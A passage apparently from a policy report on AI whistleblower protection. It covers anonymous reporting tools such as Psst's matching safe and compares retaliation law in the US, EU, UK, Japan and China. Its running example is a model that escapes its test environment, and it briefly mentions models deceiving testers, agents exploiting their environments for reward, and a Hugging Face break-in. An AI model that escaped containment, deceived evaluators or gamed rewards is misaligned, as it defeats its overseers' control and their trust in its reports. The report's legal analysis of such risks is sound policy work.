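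Gibson acknowledges that the safe also has technical weaknesses. At its launch, a Psst lawyer had access to the key that decrypts the deposits, and an opponent could sue to get it. Researchers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) have built a prototype that would remove this weakness. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* explains that the software encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and spreads them across independent servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports arrive with the same company and type of issue. Until then, no single lawyer or server could read a report, even under a court order.

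Better cryptography doesn't help if nobody else reports. Suppose k people know about an incident and each has a 5% chance of depositing a report, whatever the others do. Once one person has, the chance that at least one more will is 1 − 0.95^(k−1). A match is almost certain with 200 people, but the chance is 43% with 12 and just under 10% with three. The real chance may be higher, because an incident that alarms one engineer will probably alarm another, or lower, because colleagues who have a faster way to report may never use the safe.

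Psst loosely modeled its safe on Callisto, a service that matches students' reports of sexual assault by the same person. Matching suits repeat offenders because they may have many victims, each with a separate experience to report. But a dangerous AI test may happen once, in front of three people, and if only one of them reports it, the report would sit unread while the hazard continued.

A match can even make reporters in a small group easier to identify. If the company learns that two of the three people who knew have reported, each of the three has a two in three chance of being a reporter, up from one in three with a single report. The company may still hesitate to punish them, since firing two or three members of a safety team is more conspicuous than firing one.

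Broad categories can match unrelated reports. Two reports labeled "AI safety" at the same company could concern different events, and a system that released them automatically would expose both without either confirming the other. A company could also have a loyal employee deposit a fake concern and wait for an introduction. Psst has lawyers check the match and ask both people for consent, which offers some protection against this. Removing the lawyers would make the safe more private but take away that check.

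### What anonymity costs

If someone reports in an unsigned note that a model deceived its testers, the recipient may need to know which test and which version of the model, but has no way to ask the reporter. A two-way mailbox mostly fixes this. The reporter gets login details when sending the report and uses them later to read and answer questions. The AI Office and Third Opinion both offer this kind of mailbox. Psst's safe didn't have one at launch, so people had to move to an encrypted messaging app to continue the conversation.

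Third Opinion stores no email addresses, so it can't notify reporters when a reply is waiting. Instead, it asks them to log in every day or two after submitting a question, and it deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. That protects someone whose company later searches their laptop, but a frightened reporter who stays away for a month would have to start again.

Anonymous claims are also harder to verify, and AI has made convincing forgeries easier to produce. ASML's tools can at least show that a reporter works at the company. One is a browser extension that can confirm that someone's LinkedIn account lists a verified work email, without collecting their name. Another generates a unique grocery list for the person to send from their work address, and the email's cryptographic signature proves that it came from the company's domain. A third checks that the person is connecting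 from the company's network.

The last two leave traces in the employer's systems, which Psst's advice to avoid work devices is meant to prevent. A grocery list stops looking harmless once the security team knows what to search for, and ASML has published its code. The LinkedIn method seems safer. None of these tools shows that the report is true, so a recipient would still need documents or a second witness.

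A lawyer can solve several of these problems by acting as a go-between. The lawyer knows the client's name, can check where they work, and can pass questions and answers between the client and the authority without revealing the client's identity. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept tips through a lawyer or through an anonymous online platform. Clients have to pay for the lawyer unless a group like Psst does, and the arrangement relies on courts and governments respecting legal privilege.

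Anonymity can also weaken a reporter's retaliation case if the company fires them anyway. The worker usually needs evidence that the employer knew or suspected who had reported, and a channel that hid the name well will leave less of it. A dated record held by a lawyer can prove that the worker reported, but not that the employer had found out. Records of the employer's internal searches for the source would be much better evidence, if the worker's lawyer could obtain them.

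For this reason, some people are safer if the employer knows who they are. Beri and Baker point out that a public identity makes retaliation easier to see and may deter it. A reporter who believes that a manager has already guessed can have a lawyer identify them to the company in writing. This permanently gives up their anonymity, but the company can no longer say that it didn't know. Doing so makes little sense for someone who is still one of 200 suspects, but more if there are only three.

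### Does anonymity bring in more reports, or better ones?

Many people want anonymity. Some signatories of the 2024 open letter withheld their names, some people avoid the UN for fear of reprisals, and the vast majority of Psst's new clients want to remain anonymous. But some people who ask for anonymity might have reported without it, and a service that advertises anonymity attracts people who value it.

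Keating (2026) argues in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* that anonymous reporting is growing and will keep growing because of job insecurity, general instability and fear of retaliation. If he is right, the growth could come from people who used to stay silent or from people who used to sign their reports. The second kind of growth would make reports harder to use without increasing their number.

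Of the 30 well-known whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, only four sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. This rate probably overstates the usual risk, because a list of famous cases will tend to miss people whose anonymity held. Manning and Winner had also leaked US government secrets, and a state has far more power to investigate a leak than a company does. Beri and Baker expect anonymous tips to encourage reporting by reducing the personal risk. This is plausible, but they can't test it with their data, since everyone in the sample reported.

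Anonymity could raise or lower the quality of reports. Someone who can't be held responsible for a false claim may be less careful, but the people who know the most about a model may also have the most to lose by signing their names. More reports are also useful only if someone can read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small to handle them.

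A company with many offices could find out more by offering an anonymous option in half of them, chosen at random, and comparing how many reports each group produced and how many proved accurate. AI companies may be too small to do this alone, but several could pool their results. Some figures will also come from California, where the attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports starting in January 2027. The summary will cover only reports the attorney general has reviewed, so it will miss those that never leave a company's internal channel.

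## Which employees does the law protect, and for saying what?

If a confidential channel fails and the employer learns who reported, the reporter needs a law that forbids retaliation. These laws differ on whom they cover, what the report must be about, who must receive it and what the reporter must believe. A reporter usually has to meet all four conditions, so someone who reports a real danger to the wrong official can have no protection.

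Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that a model can escape the isolated environment where the company tests it. The engineer tells a regulator, and the company fires the engineer for it. No rule required the company to contain the model during tests. The engineer works in the place whose law applies, and nobody disputes the motive for the firing. The engineer would probably have a case in New York and might have one in London or Paris, but probably not in Tokyo or Beijing.

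### One industry at a time

In almost every US state, an employer can fire someone for any reason that no law forbids. Congress has protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, often after a disaster, rather than passing a general ban on retaliation. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. More than 20 federal statutes now protect whistleblowers in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, but none is about AI.

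Some of these statutes protect people who report dangers as well as crimes. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that railroad workers are protected when they report "hazardous safety or security conditions". A track inspector who reports a weak bridge therefore has clearer protection than an engineer who reports that a model escaped its test environment.

An AI worker can sometimes rely on a law written for another industry. Sarbanes-Oxley may protect employees of a listed company if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Like the commission's rule against gag clauses, Sarbanes-Oxley would help the engineer only if the company had misled investors about escapes.

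A federal law on government contracts may be more useful. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code protects employees of companies with federal contracts or grants when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a test that federal law generally reserves for government employees. The leading AI companies sell to the government, so some of their staff may already have this protection. But the people who can receive a protected report are mostly members of Congress, inspectors general, officials who oversee the contract and the company's own investigators. An engineer who wrote to another regulator could lose a retaliation claim for that reason, and the company could also argue that the danger was unrelated to its contract.

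California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry and lets them report to any government agency. Bullock and Arnold call it the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies. But employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the information they report reveals a violation of a law or regulation, so the statute doesn't help the engineer in the example, who has no violation to report.

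They describe a harder case, in which a safety test shows that a new model can plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a law that fits these facts, but an employee deciding whether to speak up beforehand can't know whether a court will find the company's conduct illegal.

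### California's exception for catastrophes

California passed SB 53 partly to close this gap. Since January 2026, the law has forbidden developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. It also protects those employees when they report violations of its own safety rules. In both cases, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information, so someone who misreads a log can still be protected if the mistake was reasonable.

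The danger has to result from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

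The engineer's model fits the last of these kinds, but a model that evades control isn't necessarily a catastrophic risk. The engineer would also need good reason to think that an escape could kill dozens of people or destroy a huge amount of property. Bullock and Arnold's model, with tens of millions of dollars in expected damage, would fall far short of the property threshold. An exact prediction of the Hugging Face break-in would also fall far short, judging by any public estimates of the damage. An employee who predicted something worse would have needed evidence for it.

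The law's protection from retaliation, like its internal reporting channels, applies only to "covered employees", the staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Coverage therefore depends on an employee's duties rather than on what they know. At OpenAI, the staff who responded to the June 27 alert would probably qualify. An engineer who worked on training and noticed that agents earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings might not, even though that engineer could have understood the cause better than the responders did.

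The permitted recipients are the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's manager and any other covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from developers and members of the public, but that office isn't a permitted recipient. An employee who reported there as a member of the public might therefore not be protected, even though the same report to the attorney general would be.

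*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had sought. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the proposed federal test because it sets no death-toll or dollar threshold and better suits the uncertainty of AI risks.

Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, presented it as carrying out the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. In their report, they took no position on any particular bill but advised legislators to match thresholds to a policy's purpose. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, so its drafters had a reason to use one definition of catastrophe throughout. Limiting protection to risk staff also makes it harder for an unhappy employee in another department to turn a grievance into a safety report.

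That reasoning works better for the developers' duties than for the protection of employees. A company can estimate in advance whether a model might kill 50 people because it has the model, the test results and a team to study them, while an employee may have seen one strange log. If the law requires that employee to judge the scale of a possible disaster before reporting, the people with the earliest and least complete evidence get the weakest protection. Limiting protection to certain job duties seems even harder to defend, since an attorney general can easily discard a poor report from the marketing department.

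### New York's broader rule

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects people in every industry who report dangers. Since an amendment took effect in January 2022, it has covered current and former employees and many independent contractors. It protects them when they report an employer's activity, policy or practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't limit protection to safety staff.

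Workers can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes legislators, courts, regulators and the police. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, unless they reasonably believe that there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, that the supervisor would destroy evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

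This is probably the best law now in force in the United States for the engineer in the example. The company might argue that the model's escape was an event rather than a company practice. The engineer could answer that continuing to test the model in an environment it can escape is a practice. An engineer who had told nobody inside the company would have a weaker case, unless the danger was imminent or another exception applied.

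### What counts as a substantial and specific danger?

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from federal law on government employees, and *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) shows how judges apply it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that her force was too small and that accidents had increased on a parkway near the capital because fewer officers patrolled it. Her superiors dismissed her. A federal appeals court said that judges deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. Harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions" doesn't count. Chambers won her job back in 2011.

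For a model that escapes its tests, the answers to these questions could vary widely with the details. If it has already reached the internet twice, further escapes are likely and could happen at any time. The harm may be minor if the model only downloads software, but people could die if it can break into hospital networks. An employee who writes that "this model might one day become uncontrollable" would probably fail on likelihood and timing. An employee who reports that the model left the test network on two specific dates, through a flaw that nobody has fixed, has a much better chance of being protected.

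Bullock and Arnold accept that under this limit, "for better or worse", highly speculative fears would probably have no protection. They defend the limit as a way to keep disgruntled staff from handing valuable secrets to competitors. But the list of permitted recipients already largely prevents this, because it includes regulators and not competitors. The stronger argument for excluding speculation is that regulators have limited time, but the exclusion could also leave out serious warnings about abilities that nobody has yet observed in a released model.

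### The Grassley bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would apply a version of this test to AI workers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. One of the Democrats, Chris Coons, argued that technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

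The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general or any member of Congress. Inside the company, they could tell a supervisor or someone they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. They would have to reasonably believe that they were describing one of three things:

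- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system or otherwise acquire it

In *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment ask Congress to delete the words about failing to respond, because they are undefined and could make a whistleblower prove two things instead of one. An employee at OpenAI who knew that on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert could point to a bad response. But an engineer who discovers an escape route before anyone else and goes straight to a regulator has no response to criticize, since the company hasn't had a chance to respond. The bill formally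 lets people report outside the company first, yet this wording could leave them unprotected if they do.

The engineer might do better under the provision on theft. A thief may be able to use the same hole that let the model out of its test environment, and the provision requires only that the lapse "could potentially" allow someone to acquire the technology. It does not require a substantial danger or a poor response. Whether it protects the engineer would depend on how the model escaped. If the model had tricked an employee into opening a link, the escape would be harder to describe as a risk of theft.

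The bill also has gaps in what it treats as illegal. Because the first category is limited to federal law, someone who reports a breach of SB 53 would have to show that it also involved a danger or a security lapse. The definition of an artificial system excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or map navigation. A company might try to stretch that exclusion to cover an AI assistant inside ordinary office software, even one that had begun attacking other computers.

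In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential and passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of getting a vote. The original bill already covered contractors, although they credit the amendment with adding them. Lawmakers would still have to adopt the amendment, and the House and Senate would then have to keep it in the final version of the defense bill.

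### Other federal drafts

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a much larger AI law for public comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft's whistleblower section copies much of Grassley's bill, including which people are covered and who may receive their reports. But it omits the bill's categories for danger and theft, and defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law related to AI.

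The danger test may still apply indirectly. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. Congress, 2026) also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which contains the words "substantial and specific danger". A court could read this as giving private workers the same right, or it could decide that the paragraphs protect only federal employees. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law, which would help a company argue for the narrow reading. Writing out the danger test in full in the bill would prevent this argument.

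The ambiguity matters especially in California, because the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and these might include SB 53's whistleblower protections. If those protections were overridden and the courts also chose the narrow reading, Californian safety staff would lose protection they now have. New York's general whistleblower law would remain in force, since the draft spares laws that apply to every industry. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the whistleblower section has no expiry date.

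Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on July 23, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in became public. It would require AI developers to publish information and report serious incidents, and the largest would have to accept outside assessment. But none of the nine sections described in the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, protects whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, describes the omission as odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for incident reports open to any member of the public, and an employee could lose their job for using it. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, so he may intend to pass the protections separately.

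The FRONTIER Act could still help whistleblowers indirectly by making more dangerous conduct illegal. It would require developers to report a loss of control over a model, which the Canary Institute interprets in its post as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, a company that hid such an escape would be breaking federal law, and an employee who revealed this could rely on statutes that protect only reports of violations. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models. If such rules applied to testing, the engineer in the example would have a violation to report.

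The act would block states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A ban on retaliation is none of these, so SB 53's protection for reports of danger would probably survive. But employees would have fewer violations of SB 53 to report if its transparency rules were blocked.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress that would override some state laws. Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The bill's effect on SB 53's whistleblower rules depends on the new wording.

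None of these proposals is law. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed Grassley's bill as only introduced in June, thirteen months after he presented it. Bullock and Arnold had thought in 2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had support from both parties and little opposition from industry. The FRONTIER Act is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Eleven other or overlapping AI measures cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

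### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, job applicants, former staff, self-employed workers, shareholders, volunteers and people who work for a company's suppliers, as long as they learned of the problem through work. It also covers colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower.

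The directive is stricter about the content of a report, which has to concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, data protection or financial services. Article 87 of the AI Act added breaches of that act to the list from August 2, 2026. Before then, an AI worker's concern had to fit one of the older fields. Those fields covered a chatbot that leaked medical records, under data protection law, but might not have covered a model that deceived its testers.

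Under the directive, breaches also include acts that are not strictly illegal but "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. It protects people who report reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it, so an engineer who makes an understandable mistake about the scope of the AI Act can still be protected.

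This matters because the AI Act's scope is confusing. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including a loss of human control. A company that does nothing after learning that its model escapes its tests may well be breaching that duty. But the act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The engineer in the example would have a fairly good case if the model was already on sale in Europe. If it was still an internal prototype, the company could argue that the act didn't apply, and the engineer would have to show that it was reasonable to think it did.

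In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. It did not postpone the whistleblower protection. A worker who reports a high-risk system can claim that protection now, but there are fewer breaches to report until the duties apply. The postponement doesn't affect the engineer's case, which falls under the rules for general-purpose models that have applied since August 2025.

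People can report directly to a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office without first telling their employer. Each member state writes the directive into its own law and can offer more protection than the directive requires. France protects people who report in good faith a threat or harm to the general interest, even if no law has been broken. Ireland protects people who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. An engineer in either country could therefore have a case even if the AI Act didn't apply.

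### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

Since 1999, British law has protected workers who report danger. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The act covers employees, agency staff and some contractors.

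The word "likely" could cause the engineer difficulty. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal interpreted the same word, in a neighboring provision on legal obligations, to mean more probable than not. Suppose the engineer reasonably believes there is a 5% chance that the model will attack a hospital network and kill 60 people. The company could use the tribunal's reading to argue that a 5% chance is too low. The engineer could answer that patients exposed to a 5% risk of death are already in danger, even if most will come to no harm. Under SB 53, 60 deaths would be enough, and the parties would argue instead about whether a 5% chance was a material risk.

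A British worker who reports outside the company also has to choose the right body. The government keeps a list of "prescribed" regulators and the subjects each one covers, and a worker who reports to one must reasonably believe the allegation is substantially true. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to the public from work activities, so it might be a lawful choice for the engineer, although it is better known for inspecting building sites. If the engineer picks a body that isn't responsible for the subject, the report must meet the much stricter conditions for wider disclosure.

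Amendments to Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on December 1, 2026. They extend protection to freelancers, forbid employers to search for a whistleblower's identity without good reason, and add criminal penalties for some retaliation. But the act still covers only reports connected with offenses and fines under listed laws, so it doesn't protect people who report lawful dangers. Japan's 2025 AI law encourages development and cooperation and has no penalties of its own, so the act wouldn't protect an employee who reported only that a company had ignored it. The engineer would have no case under the act unless the escape also involved an offense such as illegal access to a computer.

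China has some of the world's leading AI companies but no general law against retaliation by private employers. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers networks and requires the authorities to keep the informant's identity confidential. Its Work Safety Law forbids employers to punish workers who report workplace safety problems, though it is aimed at places such as mines and factories. In 2019 the central government called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who reveal serious violations. These measures help someone whose report the authorities welcome, but they give a dismissed AI engineer no clear claim against the company. Reporting to a foreign regulator could also expose the engineer to prosecution for disclosing state or commercial secrets.

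The table compares the main laws and proposals. All require some form of reasonable belief rather than proof, except China's, which have no comparable test.

| | Who is covered | Lawful dangers | Main outside recipients | The engineer who reports an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, general law** | Employees | No | Any government agency | No |
| **SB 53** | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only catastrophic ones | Attorney general, federal authorities | Only with the right duties and evidence of a possible catastrophe |
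| **New York** | Employees and many contractors | Yes | Public bodies, normally after telling a supervisor | Probably |
| **Grassley's bill** | Employees and contractors | Yes, if the response was poor | Regulators, police, Congress | Probably, if the company knew and did too little |
| **Great American AI Act draft** | Employees and contractors | Unclear | Regulators, police, Congress | Unclear |
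| **FRONTIER Act** | Nobody | No | Has a channel but no shield | No |
| **EU directive** | Almost anyone with a work connection | Only if they defeat the purpose of EU rules | National authorities, EU bodies | Probably for a model on the market, less clear for a prototype |
| **United Kingdom** | Workers | Yes, if harm is likely | Prescribed regulators | Perhaps |
| **Japan** | Employees, freelancers and officers | No | The responsible authority | No |
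| **China** | No general protection | No | The authorities | No |

### When a reporter may go public

SB 53, New York's law and the federal proposals don't protect an engineer who talks to a newspaper after the regulator does nothing, because journalists aren't among their permitted recipients.

The EU directive usually protects public disclosure only if the reporter has already gone to an authority and got no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. Reporters can skip this step if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also skip it if the authority would probably expose them to retaliation or fail to deal with the breach, for example because it is colluding with the company. An immediate call to a journalist might be justified if a model was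 already breaking into hospitals, but probably not if it had escaped once and was now switched off.

The British rules also require going public to be reasonable in all the circumstances, and they exclude people who do it for personal gain. The worker must normally have raised the matter before, or fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. A separate rule relaxes these conditions for "exceptionally serious" failures. Japan allows disclosure to the press in a few situations, including an imminent danger to life, but only about the offenses its act covers.

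The European Convention on Human Rights also guarantees freedom of expression, which can protect disclosures that no whistleblower statute covers. The leading case is *Halet v. Luxembourg*. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, and in 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. The documents showed how the companies legally paid very little tax. The Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000 because they thought the documents added too little to public knowledge to justify the harm to PwC.

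In February 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to five that Luxembourg had violated Raphaël Halet's freedom of expression. It applied six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Judges consider whether the whistleblower had another effective channel, whether the information was authentic and whether he or she acted in good faith. They also weigh the public interest in the information against the harm its disclosure caused, and consider how severe the punishment was.

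The Court also said that information can be in the public interest even if nobody broke the law. It gives the most weight to information about illegal conduct, then to lawful but reprehensible conduct, and then to matters that deserve public debate. It accepted that an employee may be justified in going straight to the media when the problem is the employer's normal and lawful business, since managers can hardly be expected to correct something they chose to do.

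This could help an engineer whose company knows that its model escapes and has decided to keep testing it. Complaining to the managers who decided this may be pointless, and the public has an obvious interest in knowing. But a newspaper story that explained how the model got out could help someone exploit the same flaw, which would count heavily against the engineer. The engineer would have a better argument if they described the danger but left out the method.

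The weakness of *Halet* is that nobody can confidently predict the result. Luxembourg's courts and an earlier panel of the European Court, which voted five to two, weighed the same disclosure and reached the opposite conclusion before the Grand Chamber reversed the panel's decision. The final judgment came more than ten years after Halet disclosed the documents. A statute that plainly stated the conditions for protection would be much more helpful to an engineer deciding whether to call a journalist.

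## How is a retaliation claim decided, and how often does it succeed?

A worker whose report qualifies for legal protection still has to win the case. The employer usually gives another reason for the dismissal and holds most of the records that could test it, so the outcome depends heavily on which side has to prove what. It also depends on how long the worker can keep the case going, since the best-known recent American case lasted 14 years.

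### Filing a claim

A dismissed worker in the United States may have only 30 days to complain of retaliation. That is the deadline for workers punished for reporting an unsafe workplace, who complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department. Workers punished for reporting fraud at listed companies also complain to OSHA, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives them 180 days. An engineer who waited two months could still use Sarbanes-Oxley but would have lost any workplace safety claim.

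OSHA investigates retaliation claims and can order a remedy. If the Labor Department hasn't made a final decision after 180 days, someone with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim can start again in federal court. Someone with a workplace safety claim can't, because only the department can sue on that worker's behalf. Employees covered by California's SB 53 can go straight to state court.

The worker then has to show that the report met the law's conditions. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that safety staff may use a company's anonymous internal channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but that they need reasonable cause for that belief to sue for retaliation. Reasonable cause is harder to show, so someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion through the channel, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under SB 53.

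### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray joined the Swiss bank UBS in 2011 to write research on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Federal rules required him to do this independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint and said it was cutting costs. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor who recommended removing him had recently given him a strong performance review.

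Sarbanes-Oxley splits the burden of proof between the worker and the employer, an arrangement known as burden shifting. The worker must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. In 2017 a jury found that Murray had met his burden and UBS had not met its own.

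The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the trial judge had not told jurors that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices took retaliatory intent to mean something like animus and found no such requirement in the statute. A manager who bears a whistleblower no ill will can still break the law by firing them because their report upset an important client. The justices also noted that Congress had designed burden shifting to favor workers, because an employer's motives are hard for them to prove.

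The worker must show that someone involved in the decision knew about the report. Murray's jurors asked the judge whose state of mind counted, and whether it was enough for someone to contribute "inactively", as in "I'm not fighting for him". The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of his complaints had affected the decision because of them. At an AI company, the executive who signs a list of layoffs may never have heard of an engineer's report. The engineer could still win by showing that a manager who had heard of it added the engineer's name to the list.

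The Supreme Court left open UBS's other objection, which was to the trial judge's definition of a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three Second Circuit judges held that this was too loose, because a report must actually help to cause the dismissal, and threw out the verdict again. They gave the example of a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower. The report has affected how the dismissal came about, but it may not have been a reason for it.

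The judges in the majority are right that a report that only delays a dismissal hasn't caused it. But ten other federal appeals courts had described a contributing factor in much the same words as the trial judge. The majority replied that none of those courts had been deciding how to instruct a jury. It found that Murray's jurors might have misunderstood the test, not that they had.

UBS (2025) argued that jurors could have found from the evidence that Murray's complaints merely delayed his dismissal. According to *Murray Cert Reply* (2025), the brief Murray's lawyers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, UBS also called the disagreement between the courts "pure semantics". The lawyers answered that judges would hardly overturn a jury's verdict over semantics. In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time, so the stricter wording applies in New York, Connecticut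 and Vermont. The same statutory test governs whistleblower claims in various industries, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025).

### One set of facts, five rules

SB 53 copies the Sarbanes-Oxley test and specifies that the developer must have had "legitimate, independent reasons" for what it did. According to LawAI, employees who sue under California's general whistleblower statute also benefit from this test.

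Under Article 21(5) of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, in *Chapter VI Protection Measures* (2020), a worker has to prove only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the employer retaliated, unless the employer proves that it had "duly justified grounds". The directive doesn't specify how strong this proof must be.

The phrase "duly justified grounds" is open to dispute, because an employer might have a good reason to dismiss someone but act on it only because that person had reported. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* points to Recital 93 of the directive, which requires the employer to show that its action "was not linked in any way to the reporting". The network also wants national laws to require clear and convincing evidence. A recital helps judges interpret a directive but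 isn't binding, so courts in different countries could decide such cases differently.

Suppose an engineer tells a public authority that a model can escape its test environment, and the engineer's manager finds out. Six weeks later the company cuts one job from a team of ten, and the manager picks the engineer. The engineer had good reviews, but their project was about to end. After hearing the evidence, a judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the report played some part in the choice, and a 60% chance that the manager would have picked the engineer without it. Both can be true, because the manager may have been glad to lose the engineer over the report and also had enough other reason to pick them.

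This leaves a 40% chance that the engineer would have kept the job if they had not made the report, and a 30% chance that the report played no part. Judges rarely use such numbers, but the numbers make the rules easier to compare.

| Rule | What the engineer must prove | What the company must prove | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US workplace safety law** | The job would have been safe without the report (40%) | Nothing | Company |
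| **Free-speech claims by US public employees** | The report was a motivating factor (70%) | It would probably have done the same anyway (60%) | Company |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53** | The report was a contributing factor (70%) | The same, but by clear and convincing evidence (60% is too low) | Engineer |
| **EU directive, if a good reason is enough** | A report and a dismissal | It would probably have done the same anyway (60%) | Company |
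| **EU directive, read with Recital 93** | A report and a dismissal | The report probably played no part (30%) | Engineer |

The European presumption helps most when the worker knows almost nothing about how the employer reached its decision. Without evidence linking the report to that decision, the engineer would lose under Sarbanes-Oxley before the company had to prove anything, whereas under the directive the company would lose if it offered no explanation. British law is less favorable to the engineer, because a dismissal claim there depends on whether the report was the main reason, and a report that was one of several reasons may not be enough.

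### What an early ruling settles

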